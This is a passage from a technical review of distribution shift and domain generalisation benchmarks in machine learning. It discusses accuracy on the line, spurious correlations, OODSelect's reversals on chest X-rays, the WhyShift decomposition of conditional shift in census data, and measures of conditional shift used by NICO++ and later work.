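Many researchers have read these plots as evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. If models often relied on such correlations, some of those with the highest in-distribution accuracy should fall far below the line, and in most of the plots they do not. If these researchers are right, a developer with no data from the new domain could choose the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, which would also solve the tuning problem that DomainBed exposed.

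Results for specialised methods support this reading. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue that any measure of robustness has to control for accuracy. Suppose that all models lie on a line where the probit of out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.7 times the probit of in-distribution accuracy. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy then has 81.5% on the shifted data, a drop of 8.5 points, while a model with 99% drops by only 4.2 points. The second model's drop is smaller only because its in-distribution accuracy is higher. Once accuracy is controlled for, a method improves robustness only if it lifts models above the line. Most of the methods that Taori and colleagues tested on natural shifts often failed to do so, and only training on more diverse data helped under several shifts.

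There is also a theory of why a line might appear. Miller and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose inputs form round, bell-shaped clouds. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the clouds in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with Φ⁻¹ as the probit,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

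The random movement has little effect because, in a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, including the one the classifier uses. The theory also predicted that noise would disrupt the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data if it changed the covariance between pixels. When Miller and colleagues gave the added noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

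The theory relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy assumes that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on what the models have learned. A spurious correlation that reverses violates this assumption, because training encourages models to rely on the feature that changes. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. They also leave open whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the only way, or even the best, to raise out-of-distribution accuracy.

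### Datasets with other patterns

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which higher in-distribution performance went with lower out-of-distribution performance. On these datasets, improving in-distribution performance eventually makes a model worse in the new domain, so the best model for that domain has to give up some in-distribution performance. The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance also fails to hold in some tabular data.

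They also argue that a study that keeps only the models with the highest in-distribution performance will discard the ones that would have revealed an inverse relation. The study then reports a benign pattern partly because of how it selected models. In DomainBed's results for IRM on Coloured MNIST, for example, tuning on the training domains hid an advantage of more than 30 points.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can produce an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, even without a feature that predicts the label. The model may use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, which barely reduces accuracy until those features shift. Under these conditions, more training data can raise in-distribution accuracy while lowering out-of-distribution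 accuracy.

### One stable feature and one spurious feature

A small example shows when a test set reveals reliance on a spurious feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often. In every domain, the stable feature is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature is m times y, plus separate noise with the same standard deviation, where m sets how strongly the feature is linked to the label. In the training domain m is 1, so the two features are equally useful for predicting y.

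A classifier gives the stable feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of w, adds them up and predicts the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + m\,w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a probit back into an accuracy. With m = 1, accuracy rises from 84.1% for a model that ignores the spurious feature (w = 0) to 92.1% for one that weights both equally (w = 1). Standard training would therefore find the second. The table shows how the two models do as m changes in the test domain.

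| Strength m in the test domain | Stable feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.1% | 63.8% |
| −1 (full reversal) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

At m = 0.5, the spurious feature has lost half its strength, but the model that uses it still performs better. The other model performs better only when m falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In a test domain where m is above that value, a method scores worse for removing the spurious feature, even though the feature is unstable and might reverse in the next domain.

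*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) states such a condition for real benchmarks. The correlation between the label and the non-causal features must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

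The example shows why. If m is zero or negative in the test domain, raising w from 0 to 1 steadily increases accuracy in training and lowers it in testing, so models that differ only in w lie on a falling curve. But models can also differ in general quality. Suppose they all weight the two features equally, and some also give weight to an irrelevant feature, which only adds noise. With a weight of about 2.4 on that feature, accuracy is 76.0% in the training domain and 63.8% in a test domain with m = 0. Without it, the figures are 92.1% and 76.0%. On a probit scale, these models lie exactly on a rising line, because each one's test probit is half its training probit. But they all do worse in the test domain than the model that uses only the stable feature.

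So a rising line can mean that the spurious feature does no harm, or that all the models rely on it to the same extent. A researcher can tell these apart only by including models that rely on it less, and few standard training runs produce such models.

### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but the shift between its training and test data does not make those correlations harmful. They audited leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found that all but a few show a sign of misspecification called accuracy on the line, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

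Coloured MNIST meets the condition when the test domain has reversed colours, but the result also depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that ordinary methods did badly on the reversed domain when colour had the usual relation to the label in all the training domains. Adding a training domain with a weaker form of the usual relation left a large difference in performance between the worst domain and the typical one, but adding one where the relation was mostly reversed nearly eliminated that difference.

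For natural data, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events that change the correlations from outside, such as a pandemic. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of their work by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a medical example. A model trained to recognise a collapsed lung learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. At another hospital that treats patients before taking the same X-rays, the shortcut would still work, so a test there would not reveal it. The shortcut would fail for patients who do not yet have a tube, who most need the diagnosis.

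They advise choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not averaging results over datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) similarly requires that standard training fail on a benchmark before the benchmark can measure progress on spurious correlations. Both make sense for comparing methods that remove such correlations. But like WILDS, a collection built this way cannot show how often the problem occurs. A test set with accuracy on the line may be more useful to a developer who wants to know a model's average accuracy at a typical new hospital.

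### Searching a test set for reversals

A test set can also contain both kinds of example, some on which the spurious feature still helps and others on which it misleads. If the first kind is more common, the average will rise with in-distribution accuracy and hide the second. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for the second kind without any labels for groups or attributes:

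1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy on held-out data.
2. Run every model on every example from the test domain, and record which answers are correct.
3. Give each test example a selection value between 0 (left out) and 1 (included), and calculate each model's accuracy on the selected examples.
4. Calculate the correlation across models between this accuracy and in-distribution accuracy, both on the probit scale.
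5. Adjust the selection values by gradient descent to make the correlation as low as possible while keeping the subset close to a required size.
6. Measure the correlation on the chosen subset again, using models that played no part in choosing it.

With d test examples, selection values $s_j$ and a required size S, step 5 minimises

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\; \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}},\, \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{out}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

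where λ sets how strictly the subset must have the required size. The correlation is Pearson's, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. An example lowers it if the models with high in-distribution accuracy tend to get that example wrong and the weaker models tend to get it right.

The strongest case is a chest X-ray task in which models predict whether a patient has any abnormal finding. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a chosen subset of 55,000. On the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 over the whole test set but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images (16%).

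The table uses their detailed results, which differ slightly from these headline figures for the X-rays. For each dataset, it shows the subset they list as the largest with a clear reversal (a correlation of −0.3 or lower). The last column is the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

| Test data | All examples | Correlation, all | Chosen subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
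|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

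The reversal on the X-rays does not depend on the disputed figure. With 50,000 images the correlation is −0.83 and the rank correlation −0.87, and both are close to −1 for a subset of 30,000. The result for the online comments in CivilComments is similarly strong.

PACS is the weakest case. Only 250 of the 3,929 sketches show a reversal, the reversal barely reaches the threshold, and the rank correlation for the same sketches is positive. The rank correlation is also positive for the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, and it is only −0.22 for the 1,000 photographs from Terra Incognita. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions do not change with rank correlation. This is true of the X-rays but overstated for these three datasets, where a few unusual models may account for part of the reversal.

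### How much a chosen subset proves

One objection is that anyone who searches a large test set for a negative correlation will find one. With two models, this is almost guaranteed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, both models classify 700 correctly, only the better model gets another 200 right, only the weaker one gets another 60 right, and both get the remaining 40 wrong. The better model is 90% accurate and the weaker one 76%. If the 200 images that only the better model gets right are removed, its accuracy on the remaining 800 is 87.5%, while the weaker model's is 95%. The ranking has reversed on 80% of the data, although the two models disagree on only 60 of those images.

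Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer this objection mainly by testing on new models. They chose the examples with 60% of their models, tuned the search with another 20% and calculated the final correlations on the last 20%. If the search had merely exploited quirks of the first group, the reversal should have disappeared in the last. Models of the same family might share quirks, so the researchers also chose the subset with some families of network and tested it on others. The reversal on the X-rays weakened but remained, so it must reflect something that many networks learn from the same training data.

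Random subsets are a weaker control, because nobody would expect them to reverse the order. They kept the positive correlation of the full test set, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, which shows that subset size did not cause the reversal.

The third control used the examples that the most models got wrong, to check whether OODSelect merely finds difficult or mislabelled images. The correlation was usually zero for small subsets. This is partly inevitable, because if every model fails on every example, their accuracies do not vary and cannot correlate with anything. Larger subsets sometimes showed a reversal. The correlation was −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays, and the rank correlation was −0.74 for 2,500 images from the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, where the OODSelect subset of the same size had a positive rank correlation. Difficulty and reversal are harder to separate on some datasets than Salaudeen, Zhang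 and colleagues suggest.

They also tried selecting the test images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP. These selections often gave positive correlations and never produced the reversals that OODSelect found, so OODSelect's subsets are not just collections of unusual images.

The two-model example also limits what can be concluded from the size of a subset. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlation does not show that the best model is the worst choice for three quarters of the patients, because it describes average accuracy over a subset, and most of the images in it may be ones that nearly all the models classify correctly. The lower figure, 6%, is the doubtful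 result for PACS. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that accuracy on the line "is often an artifact" of averaging over mixed examples, but the version in the conference proceedings has "can be an artifact", which fits the evidence better.

### What causes the reversals

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations but have not identified the features responsible. On the X-rays, better models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. One label for such conditions applies to 68% of the chosen subset, compared with 61% of the full test set. The subset also differs in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. In a sample this large, small differences can be statistically significant even if they have little to do with the models' errors.

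For Terra Incognita, the chosen photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones include centred bobcats in daylight. This fits the idea that models rely on daylight scenes, but the researchers picked out these examples. They also used language and vision models to describe what distinguished the subsets, but the results were inconsistent. One description for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic".

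Different labelling rules could produce the same pattern without any spurious feature. The X-ray collections have different annotation guidelines, so the training collections' rules and the test hospital's rules may give some images different labels. A model that learned the training rules better would then make more mistakes on these images. That would be conditional shift in the whole input, and the remedy would be to agree on the labels. The pattern could also arise if better models favour one of the two labels. The share of patients without any finding is almost the same in the subset (39%) and the full test set (38%), which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation but does not rule it out.

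Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested general image-and-text models without training them on the task. These models' accuracy on the chosen subsets rose with their in-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.94 on the X-rays. This suggests that the reversal comes from something the other models learned in the training domains, and makes simple errors in the test labels a less likely cause. It does not show whether they learned a spurious feature or a different labelling rule, since both would have come from the training domains. The general models may also have been trained on these public datasets.

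To settle the question, researchers would have to change a suspected feature and leave the rest of the image alone, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they put the birds from Waterbirds on grey backgrounds. For the chest X-rays, researchers could edit out tubes and other devices and check whether the models that were best on the training collections regain their lead.

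## Predicting income in California and Puerto Rico

Different annotation rules may explain some of the reversals on chest X-rays, but nobody has measured how many. For tabular data, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in P(Y|X). Its benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a traffic accident will cause a long delay and whether a taxi ride will take more than half an hour.

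The main results cover seven pairs of domains, with models trained on the source domain and tested on the target domain. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods with up to 200 settings each, and trained more than 86,000 configurations. Each model learns from only one source domain, which rules out methods such as IRM and CORAL that compare several source domains.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

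Accuracy can fall in a new place because more people there are hard to classify, or because people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes. Liu and colleagues separate the two causes with a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. In Cai and colleagues' example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. It makes sense to compare outcomes for a given kind of person only if such people live in both states. The method therefore constructs a shared population of people who could plausibly come from either. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the source and the target, its distribution is

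$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This is high only where p and q are both high. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's error rate on source examples with input x, and $R_Q(x)$ its error rate on target examples with the same input. The increase in error then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{P(Y\mid X)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

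To estimate them, a developer needs some labelled data from the target:

1. Train a classifier to predict from the inputs alone which domain an example comes from.
2. Use its predictions to weight both datasets so that each resembles the shared population. A source example gets more weight the more it looks like a target example, and the reverse.
3. Measure the model's error on each weighted dataset. The difference between the two errors is the part due to P(Y|X).
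4. Attribute the rest of the increase to the inputs.

We can apply this to the two clinics, where 17% of patients test positive at A and 38% at B. The model predicts "healthy" for every patient. In the shared population, 24.9% test positive.

| Patients | Illness rates given the test result | Error under label shift | Error under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | Clinic A | 10.0% | 10.0% |
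| Shared population | Clinic A | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Shared population | Clinic B | 30.6% | 13.5% |
| Clinic B | Clinic B | 40.0% | 19.4% |

Under covariate shift, the method attributes the whole increase to the inputs. Under label shift, it attributes 17.1 of the 30 points, or 57%, to P(Y|X), although only the share of ill patients has changed. Cai and colleagues point out that one can also run the method with the label in place of the input. That version would attribute all 30 points to the class rates. So a large share attributed to P(Y|X) does not rule out label shift.

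### The seven pairs

For each pair, Liu and colleagues applied the method to the best version of XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The last column gives R² for the relation between source and target accuracy across all 22 methods and their settings.

| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy | Part due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
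| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

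From California to Puerto Rico, conditional shift accounts for about 9 of the 10.3 points, and source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy. Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair to have a strong covariate shift. Both datasets contain only people living in California, but people aged 25 or under make up 80% of the source data and 20% of the target data. For this pair, accuracy on the line largely holds.

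The five pairs with mostly conditional shift have lower R² values than the other two, but among these five, a larger conditional part does not go with a lower R². The taxi data have the largest conditional part and the highest R², and the accident data have the smallest conditional part and the lowest R². Seven pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

XGBoost was 92.6% accurate on the younger group, probably because few people of that age earn more than $50,000, which makes them easy to classify. The 11.2-point drop among Californians therefore does not mean that the model has learned anything wrong about older people. The decomposition counts differences in how hard groups are to classify as part of the effect of the inputs.

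The class rates also differ greatly, with 58.9% of people in the California data earning less than $50,000, compared with 89.4% in the Puerto Rico data. A model that always predicted a low income would be 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, while none of the 22 methods in the detailed results exceeds 73.6%. XGBoost misclassified 28.3% of people there. Since only 10.6% have high incomes, it must have wrongly predicted a high income for at least 17.7%. Much of the conditional shift could be label shift, as in the clinic example, but Liu and colleagues did not run the decomposition with the label in place of the input. None of their methods adjusts its outputs to the target's class rates, since that would require data from Puerto Rico.

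### Methods change places again

The table gives target accuracy for five of the methods. The balanced version of XGBoost discards examples of the more common class until both classes are the same size. χ²-DRO trains a neural network to perform well on the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, so it does not need the data to be divided into groups.

| Source → target | Logistic regression | XGBoost | XGBoost, balanced | Neural network | Neural network, χ²-DRO |
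|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | 73.2 | 71.7 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | 76.9 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| New York City → Bogotá | 73.7 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | 66.3 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| California → Oregon | 67.7 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| Younger → older | 81.5 | 81.6 | 68.5 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

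XGBoost had higher source accuracy than logistic regression on all seven pairs, by up to 4.3 points. Logistic regression did better on the target data in four of the five pairs with mostly conditional shift, although its lead on the taxi data was within the variation between runs. A developer who chose the model with the higher source accuracy would usually have chosen the worse one for those five pairs.

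Balancing the classes lowered XGBoost's score in Puerto Rico by almost 7 points. High earners make up 41% of the Californian data but only about 11% of the Puerto Rican data. Balancing raises the Californian share to 50%, so the correction that helped so much on CivilComments moves the model in the wrong direction here.

χ²-DRO was 4.3 points better than the ordinary neural network in Puerto Rico and 5.5 points worse in Louisiana. Its success in Hawaii may mean little. All five methods of this kind scored between 78.3% and 78.6% there, with hardly any variation between runs, which is what one would see if the models almost always gave the more common answer. Choosing the settings with labelled target data improved these methods considerably, much as it did for IRM in DomainBed. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the study with 60,000 configurations, Liu and colleagues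 conclude that the robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions for which a method prepares.

### A variable missing from the table

To find out who was affected by the conditional shift, Liu and colleagues trained one model on data from California and another on data from Puerto Rico, with both datasets weighted to resemble the shared population. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. With XGBoost, the models disagreed most about people with a college education who worked at least 34.5 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

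These jobs usually require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues suspected that English proficiency mattered. The census survey records it, but the standard income dataset leaves it out. In their preprint, adding it raised accuracy from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but only from 81.7% to 81.8% in California, which narrowed the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. (The published version gives the original model's accuracy as 81.4% in California and 71.8% in Puerto Rico, which does not match the 10.3-point gap it also reports.) A developer who tested only on Californian data would have had almost no reason to include the variable.

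This resembles the clinics that did not record age, where a missing column turned covariate shift into conditional shift. English proficiency may be a missing variable of the same kind, but the gain in accuracy from adding it does not prove this. If Californians with weak English tend to have low incomes, a model that uses this variable will predict low incomes for more people in Puerto Rico. That would raise accuracy there whatever the real cause of the income difference. Even the improved model is almost 10 points less accurate than always predicting a low income.

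The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where the original drop was 9.9 points, 65% of it from conditional shift. Language is an unlikely cause there. A second remedy was to collect more data. Adding labelled data from 250 people in the affected group in Puerto Rico to the training data helped more than adding data from 250 random people there. Both remedies started from labelled target data, so they are not available in domain generalisation unless a developer who knows the place can guess which variable is missing.

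### How common conditional shift is

Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that conditional shift is the main cause in 80% of the pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. Later in the published paper, they report that it causes more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%. The preprint contains the same three figures. The 87.2% figure is the best one to use because it has an explicit threshold and also appears in the appendix.

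The number of pairs used to calculate these percentages is less clear. The main text says that 169 pairs had such a large drop, but according to the appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs with the seven source domains, regardless of the drop. Large drops are much rarer. Liu and colleagues tested the Californian income model in 50 other places, and only 14 had a drop of more than 5 points.

The appendix also gives separate counts for 22 settings, each with its own source domain and task. In the 12 settings that move a census model from one state to others, 283 pairs had a drop of more than 5 points, and conditional shift caused most of the drop in 255 of them. A shift in the inputs was the main cause in three of the four accident settings, and also when the census data came from different years. The evidence that conditional shift is the main cause is therefore strong for large drops between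 places in census data, and weaker for tabular data in general. WhyShift has no medical data, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Whether a benchmark should contain conditional shift

Zhang, He and colleagues argue in *NICO++* (2023) that a benchmark for domain generalisation should have as little conditional shift as possible. If circles belong to class A in the training domains but class B in the test domain, no method could learn this from the training domains, so testing on circles would not distinguish good methods from bad ones. They want a large covariate shift to make the task hard, and labelling rules that stay the same to make it solvable.

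They propose a measure for each kind of shift. In the simplest case, where the class of models is unrestricted and each mistake counts as 1, the measure of covariate shift is

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \frac12\int \big|p_{\text{train}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)\big|\,dx$$

It is 0 if the inputs have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. Conditional shift is the share of inputs to which the training rule $f_{\text{train}}$ and the test rule $f_{\text{test}}$ give different labels. This share can differ between the training inputs and the test inputs, so Zhang and colleagues calculate both and call the smaller $M_{\min}$ and the larger $M_{\max}$. They prove that a model's test error ε satisfies

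$$M_{\max}-M_{\text{cov}}-\varepsilon_{\text{train}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}+M_{\text{cov}}+M_{\min}$$

The lower bound supports the argument about circles, because a large conditional shift can force errors on any model that fits the training data. Zhang and colleagues also use the bound to argue for a large covariate shift. That argument is less convincing, because a larger $M_{\text{cov}}$ lowers the bound and so makes it less informative, without making the task easier.

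Their full dataset has more than 230,000 photographs in 80 categories. Every category appears in the same ten settings, plus ten of its own. They estimate that it has the largest covariate shift and the smallest conditional shift of the datasets they compared. MNIST-M consists of digits on photographic backgrounds.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Conditional shift, smaller value | Conditional shift, larger value |
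|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

The result for PACS is strange, because a person would label a dog the same way in all four of the dataset's styles, and Ye and colleagues found mainly diversity shift there. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues estimate each domain's labelling rule with a network trained on that domain. A network trained on photographs makes many mistakes on sketches, and the measure counts these as disagreements between labelling rules. It therefore includes some of the failures under covariate shift that a benchmark is supposed to test.

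The lower bound also suggests that the estimates are inaccurate. For PACS, it implies a test error of at least 21% for a model with no training error, but standard training in DomainBed gave an error of 14.3%. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have divided the domains differently.

Results are steadier on NICO++ than on PACS. Across random initialisations, the accuracy of standard training had a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS. Using test data to choose the model raised accuracy by 0.39 points on NICO++ and 2.66 on PACS, so researchers who do this gain less of an unfair advantage on NICO++. The methods rank similarly to how they do on other benchmarks. Standard training reached 77.1%, IRM 77.1%, Group DRO 77.3% and CORAL 78.4%. The best of 20 methods, which averages models over the course of training, reached 78.9%. A model trained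 on the test domains reached 89.0%, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

Vaseqi and Clark (2026), in *Ego4OOD*, apply the same principle to videos from head-mounted cameras. They criticise an earlier benchmark, Argo1M, whose 60 classes are verbs with overlapping meanings. One clip, in which a person "brings down a metal iron", is labelled "bring", although the class "lower" would fit as well. Tearing open a sachet is labelled "tear" in one clip and "open" in another. Their benchmark groups 203 kinds of activity into nine broad categories, such as gardening and food preparation, and contains 20,096 clips from eight places. The same method had an accuracy of 24.9% on Argo1M and 55.7% on the new benchmark. Random guessing would give 11.6% and 13.5%.

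Broad categories are easier to tell apart, so the higher accuracy does not show that conditional shift has fallen. Ambiguous labels are not always a sign of conditional shift either. If annotators everywhere choose between "tear" and "open" at random, P(Y|X) is uncertain but identical in every domain. Conditional shift occurs only if annotators' habits differ between places. Vaseqi and Clark acknowledge that they judged conditional shift from examples without measuring it.

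They measure covariate shift by grouping the clips' features into clusters, using these to calculate an average position for each place, and combining the mean and spread of its distances to the other places into a score. The three places with the highest scores (India, an office of Facebook Reality Labs and Minnesota) also had the lowest accuracy with their main comparison method. The other five places score between 5.25 and 5.33, although their accuracy ranges from 52% to 78%. India is so far from everywhere else that the other places' scores mostly reflect their distance from India.

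Liu and colleagues object that benchmarks built on this principle omit what is common in practice. WhyShift and NICO++ share an author, Peng Cui, and the two papers agree on more than their recommendations suggest. Liu and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to do well in two places with different P(Y|X). They also expect less conditional shift in images, because annotators usually label the same picture that the model receives. By contrast, a table may omit much of what determines a person's income.

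Zhang and colleagues' principle is reasonable for comparing domain generalisation methods on photographs, since a method should not be penalised for failing to guess a new rule. But a high score on such a benchmark gives a developer little reason to expect good income predictions in Puerto Rico. In WhyShift, the largest improvement there came from adding a new variable, which a benchmark with fixed inputs does not allow.

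### Measuring conditional shift without shared inputs

Both measurement methods have trouble comparing photographs with sketches, because photographs do not determine P(Y|X) for sketches. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing labels only in the shared population. If no image could come from both domains, that population is empty and the decomposition is undefined. If the domains overlap slightly, the conditional part depends on a few unusual images. Zhang and colleagues use a network trained on photographs to predict the missing labels, so its mistakes count as conditional shift.

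Chen and Xia's proposal of 2026, which compares the labels of nearby inputs, needs neither an overlap nor such a network. Let γ* be the pairing of source inputs $x_S$ with target inputs $x_T$ that has the lowest average distance, plus a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. The conditional shift is then

$$S_{\text{cpt}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_S,x_T)\sim\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(P_S(Y\mid x_S),\,P_T(Y\mid x_T)\big)\Big]$$

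where $W_1$ is a distance between two distributions of labels. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The covariate shift $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the distance between the paired inputs, including the penalty. Chen and Xia prove that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{source}} + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}$$

Here $L_h$ limits how fast the model's output can change with the input, $L_\ell$ limits how fast the loss can change with the true label, and $L'_\ell$ limits how fast the loss can change with the model's output. The bound applies to numerical labels as well as classes.

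The measure is always defined, but it can be large even when the labelling rule has not changed. Suppose inputs above 0 have label 1 and all others have label 0, the source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the target inputs lie between 0 and 1. Every possible pair of source and target inputs then has different labels, so the conditional shift is 1, the highest possible value. Conditional shift here includes any change in labels that one would not expect from the nearest source inputs, which makes the measure useful for predicting errors.

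Random variation in the labels also causes error. The data contain one label per person rather than a probability, so Chen and Xia's estimator compares single labels. Suppose two clinics are both identical to clinic A. Among patients who test positive, 47% are ill, so two such patients chosen at random have different diagnoses about half the time. Over all patients, the estimated conditional shift would be about 12%, although the true value is zero. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this error that depends on how unpredictable the labels are. The error disappears when the input determines the label, so the estimator is better suited to clear photographs than to incomes.

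They tested the bound on Coloured MNIST and PACS, using the networks' internal features as inputs. On Coloured MNIST it followed the test error closely during training. On PACS it was much higher than the error, though the two rose and fell together. In a third test, a model predicted how stable enzymes are at high temperatures, with 60 enzyme families for training and 120 others for testing. Thousands of contestants had found this task very difficult. Chen and Xia attribute the failures to a large conditional shift between families. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding for census tables, although variation in the measured temperatures could account for part of the estimated shift.

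## Test domains already present in the pretraining data

Researchers pretrained most of the image networks in these comparisons on ImageNet or on pictures from the web, then trained them on a benchmark's own domains. An "unseen" test domain is usually one that was missing from this second stage. For example, a network tested on the cartoons in PACS has not been trained on those cartoons, but its pretraining data may include many others.

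If pretraining counts as training, such a test may not meet the WILDS definition of domain generalisation, because a large collection of web images includes almost every familiar style. If drawings make up a tenth of the pretraining images and all of the test images, for example, their share rises from 0.1 to 1, as in subpopulation shift. The comparison holds only loosely, because pretraining often uses captions, or no labels at all, instead of the benchmark's classes, but the model has still had drawings to learn from.

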